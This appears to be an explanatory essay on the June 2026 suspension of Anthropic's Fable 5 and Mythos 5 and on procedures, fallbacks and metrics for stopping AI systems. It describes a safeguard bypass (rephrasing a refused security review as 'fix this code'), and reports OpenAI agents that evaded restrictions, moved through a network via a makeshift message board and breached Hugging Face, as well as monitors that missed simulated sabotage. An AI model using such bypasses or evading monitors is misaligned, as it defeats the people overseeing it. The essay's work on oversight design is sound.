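On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. On Thursday evening Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials by Friday morning. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, and at 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A source at the company said officials cited a "national security threat" without giving details.

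The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and allowed no time for compliance, so the models were still running when the deadline passed. News Times (2026) reported that the letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

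The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not identify them in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). An IP address or payment card may suggest where a customer lives but doesn't reveal citizenship, and the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

Officials may have wanted a complete withdrawal all along. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account of a call that evening between Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amodei said the order meant the model could not remain available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the account is accurate, the department used a rule about foreigners to get a general withdrawal that it had failed to get by asking.

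The legal basis was also new. The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one.

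### The disputed evidence

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, complained that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, gave the most detailed public account of Amazon's test. The researchers gave the models code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the fixes. In principle, an attacker could compare the original code with the repaired version to locate the flaw.

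Anthropic had already argued that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that in the one case where Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every other model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over such narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and had chosen to show Moussouris the report, but nobody seems to have disputed her description of the test.

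The government's best argument is that a bypass can be dangerous even if its first demonstration is harmless, because the same trick might also work for something worse. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing it. thezvi proposes an experiment that could have settled the matter, in which someone would use the technique to attack real, unpatched software that Mythos could break into and weaker models could not. Anthropic says the technique unlocked no such ability, but its announcement doesn't describe such an experiment.

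### How service came back

The department first restored Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On June 26 it let a list of approved American organisations use it, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Vetting a short list of users was easier than deciding whether safeguards were good enough for the public. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

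Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so some lawful users still face disruption after the stop has ended. Anthropic says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a worldwide withdrawal.

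The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The dispute was about one bypass, but the agreement also covers models that did not yet exist. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

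### Why stopping suddenly can be dangerous

Perez distinguishes the simple stop of an escalator from the "sequenced shutdown" of an industrial plant, where operators must follow a set order. When a nuclear reactor's chain reaction stops, for example, the fuel still gives off about 6% of the heat it produced at full power, so pumps must keep cooling it. Switching off everything at once, including the pumps, could melt the core. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

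Security teams now use AI in live operations, and losing it during an attack can help the attacker. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on the AI models it tried to use blocked part of the clean-up, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). The company used a Chinese model instead. Its chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders need such tools "within hours or even minutes". The models had refused the requests without any outside override, but an override would have affected the defenders in a similar way. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June order had already cut off security teams in partner countries.

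Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also leave things worse than before. Sessions running on Fable failed with errors on June 12, according to The State of AI. Such a failure is a nuisance for someone writing an essay, but it would be dangerous if an agent had cancelled a hospital's old medicine deliveries and not yet booked the new ones. The safe state in that case is for every delivery to be either booked or on a list that a person has received.

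If an agent is working for a malicious controller, the host should first cut its access to the victim's systems and then stop it. The host should not wait for the agent to finish its task, which may be copying the victim's files. Only work that innocent people depend on needs to be finished in an orderly way.

### Ten steps for a stop

The procedure below is for a host that receives an order, though most of it also applies when the host acts without one. If an attack is under way, the host should freeze the account for a few minutes while it carries out the first steps.

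1. Verify the order's signatures, including any that threshold authorisation requires, and call the issuing body to confirm it and ask for its legal basis.
2. Find the narrowest intervention point that will work. In June this might have been the approved list, which the department adopted two weeks later, or a stricter filter on programming requests.
3. Identify the services that depend on the system, starting with those where an interruption could injure someone.
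4. Bring those services to a safe state, within a time limit that reflects how fast the misuse is doing harm.
5. Act. The host should revoke the agent's credentials as well as stop the model, because other software may still be able to use them.
6. Confirm the effect by trying to use the blocked system from outside and asking the victim whether the attack has ended.
7. Preserve the order, the logs, the evidence and the version of the model.
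8. Notify users of what has stopped, what they can use instead and how to appeal. A suspect's notice can wait briefly if it would let them destroy evidence.
9. Have someone who did not order the stop review it.
10. Restore service in stages, checking at each stage that the misuse has not resumed.

The second and fifth steps need tools that can act at different levels, which software companies have begun to sell. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. A host that could only halt whole accounts would have to cut off an entire company to deal with one employee.

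Confirming that a stop has worked is hard because the same model often reaches users by several routes. A notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) shows that Anthropic had to ask Amazon's cloud service to revoke access separately. Customers may also have built a model into their own products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to look for indirect connections, including aliases and automatic routing rules that might still lead to a suspended model.

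Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to review the June order before it took effect. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that letters of this kind don't need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications get, S&P Global (2026) reported. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to cancel the order on June 23, 11 days after the suspension, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so that suit never tested whether the order was lawful. A stop can easily end before a court rules on it, so an override needs a faster review. The AI Kill Switch Act sets deadlines for such a review, but only the company can use it.

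Perez found that existing rules give little guidance on when service may resume, so whoever orders a stop should write down at the time what would end it. If the June letter had specified this, Anthropic could have started work on the classifier with a clear target. If a customer turns out to be innocent, the host should restore everything immediately instead of in stages.

OpenAI used staged restoration in 2026 after pausing internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, which had repeatedly got around restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company turned these failures into tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones, so OpenAI restored limited access. A host could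 similarly replay the requests that led to a customer's suspension to check whether new safeguards block them, but this would not show what a determined person would try next.

### Fallbacks

The quickest fallback is an earlier model from the same host. Notion, which makes note-taking and office software, switched its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on the night of the order, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). The disruption lasted 18 days and 19 hours. An older model may do the work less well, and everyone may switch to it at the same time. IsDown (2026) lists "elevated errors" on Opus 4.8 about 73 minutes after Anthropic's suspension notice. The extra load might have caused them, but the model had errors earlier that week too.

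When a host stops someone from misusing a model, it must not automatically reroute that person's requests to another one. An extortionist could use the second model to write threats.

A second supplier protects a customer against one host's mistakes or failures, but gives less protection against a government. For example, in the same month as the Fable order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. thezvi quotes a security expert who describes companies signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and setting up open-weight models. Customers also need to test the substitute in advance, because a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another. Greenberg Traurig adds that a company's contracts or data rules may forbid the switch.

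Manual work is slower but doesn't depend on any supplier. It is the best fallback for a small number of urgent tasks, such as the day's hospital deliveries, if staff can get the current delivery list without the AI system and have practised working from such a list.

### What happens when nobody decides

A procedure also needs a default that applies until someone makes a decision. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, after another alert.

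OpenAI has since reversed the default for its internal agents. Axios reported in September 2026 that when a monitor raises an alarm, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. According to CyberScoop, staff receive an alert within 30 minutes, and the work pauses automatically if the problem is unresolved. Under either version, an unresolved alarm leads to a pause. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, so 30 minutes would have been soon enough. But 30 minutes is a long time in a faster attack, since an agent sending two requests a second could make 3,600 of them in that time.

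When OpenAI pauses its own tests, it mostly disrupts its own work, but a host that applied the rule to customers would disrupt theirs. If the host in the earlier base-rate example received its 1.2 million flags evenly over a year, it would get about 3,300 a day, of which about 33 would be correct. If each took ten minutes to check, the host would need nearly 70 reviewers working eight-hour days. With half that number, the rule would pause about 1,660 unchecked accounts a day, and all but about 16 would belong to innocent people. The backlog would grow daily, so many of these accounts would stay paused.

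A short default pause can still be worthwhile. On the earlier figures, an hour's pause costs an innocent customer about $2,000 and is justified if the chance of misuse exceeds 0.04%. A flag that is right 1% of the time is well above that threshold. A pause that lasts a day costs as much as the account suspension considered earlier, which a flag that accurate did not quite justify. These figures assume that a reviewer reaches the account before the pause ends. If none does, the host could restore the account at reduced speed, which the flag alone does justify.

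The right default also depends on what the system is doing. An agent sending commands to strangers' networks should pause when in doubt, while a registered hospital system should keep running until a person decides otherwise. The host should verify such customers in advance so that attackers can't claim the same treatment.

Another option is to let the user lift the pause. OpenAI's monitor for long-running internal sessions works this way, which suits an employee whose agent has done something unintended. A malicious customer would simply press "continue", so in cases of misuse someone else must lift the pause. An attacker may also try to flood the reviewers with false alarms. The attack can then proceed unnoticed if flagged sessions continue by default, while pausing them by default interrupts innocent customers until the host feels pressure to weaken the rule.

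### Measuring how well an override works

Five measures would let an outsider judge an override. The table applies them to the June order and shows what hosts and platforms are known to publish.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the alert or order until the activity ends | About four and a half hours from the letter | Dates in some incident reports |
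| Unrelated users affected | Share of those losing service who had no part in the misuse | Practically everyone | No regular figures |
| Wrongful-stop rate | Share of stops that an independent check finds mistaken or too broad | Disputed | Anthropic's totals for appeals and reversals |
| Time to appeal and restoration | From the stop to a reviewer's decision, and to the return of service | No ruling in the customer's suit; about 19 days to Fable's return | Length of some outages; median complaint times for platforms in the EU |
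| Drill results | Share of rehearsed stops that work, and how long they take | No known drill | Some tests of detection, but hardly any of a complete stop |

A host can make its time to stop look shorter by measuring from a later alert. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began stopping the test runs on the day of the July 19 alert, which was 22 days after the June 27 alert. A useful figure is measured from the first alert that a reasonable investigator would have pursued.

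The wrongful-stop rate can also be misleading, because a host that never stops anyone has a rate of zero. Outsiders should read it alongside an estimate of the misuse the host missed, which requires planted test cases. For a disputed stop such as the June order, the reviewer also needs a standard for how serious the danger was. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting such a standard for safeguard bypasses. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to find. By Moussouris's account, "fix this code" would score low on added ability and high on ease of finding.

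Published tests of detection show why drills matter. Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks by an AI model. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in every run and caught only eight in every run, so it caught the other 12 in some runs but not others. Its average detection rate per run must have been between 23% and 47%, which is lower than the 50% the company gives for malicious behaviour caught. The tests covered sabotage by a model, so they don't measure how well Anthropic detects malicious customers, but few companies have published anything as specific.

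In a fuller drill, the host could create test accounts, some imitating an attack and others imitating a security tester's lawful work, and have an outside body issue stop orders without warning the staff on duty. Observers would record which accounts stopped, how long it took, whether dependent services reached a safe state and when the lawful accounts came back. One of the orders should be forged, to test whether the staff refuse it.

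Hosts would have to repeat such drills many times to show that a stop works reliably. If 20 in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Regulators could set a common format for the results. According to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in September 2026, would have the US standards agency NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents. Those standards could require hosts to publish their failed drills as well as the successful ones.
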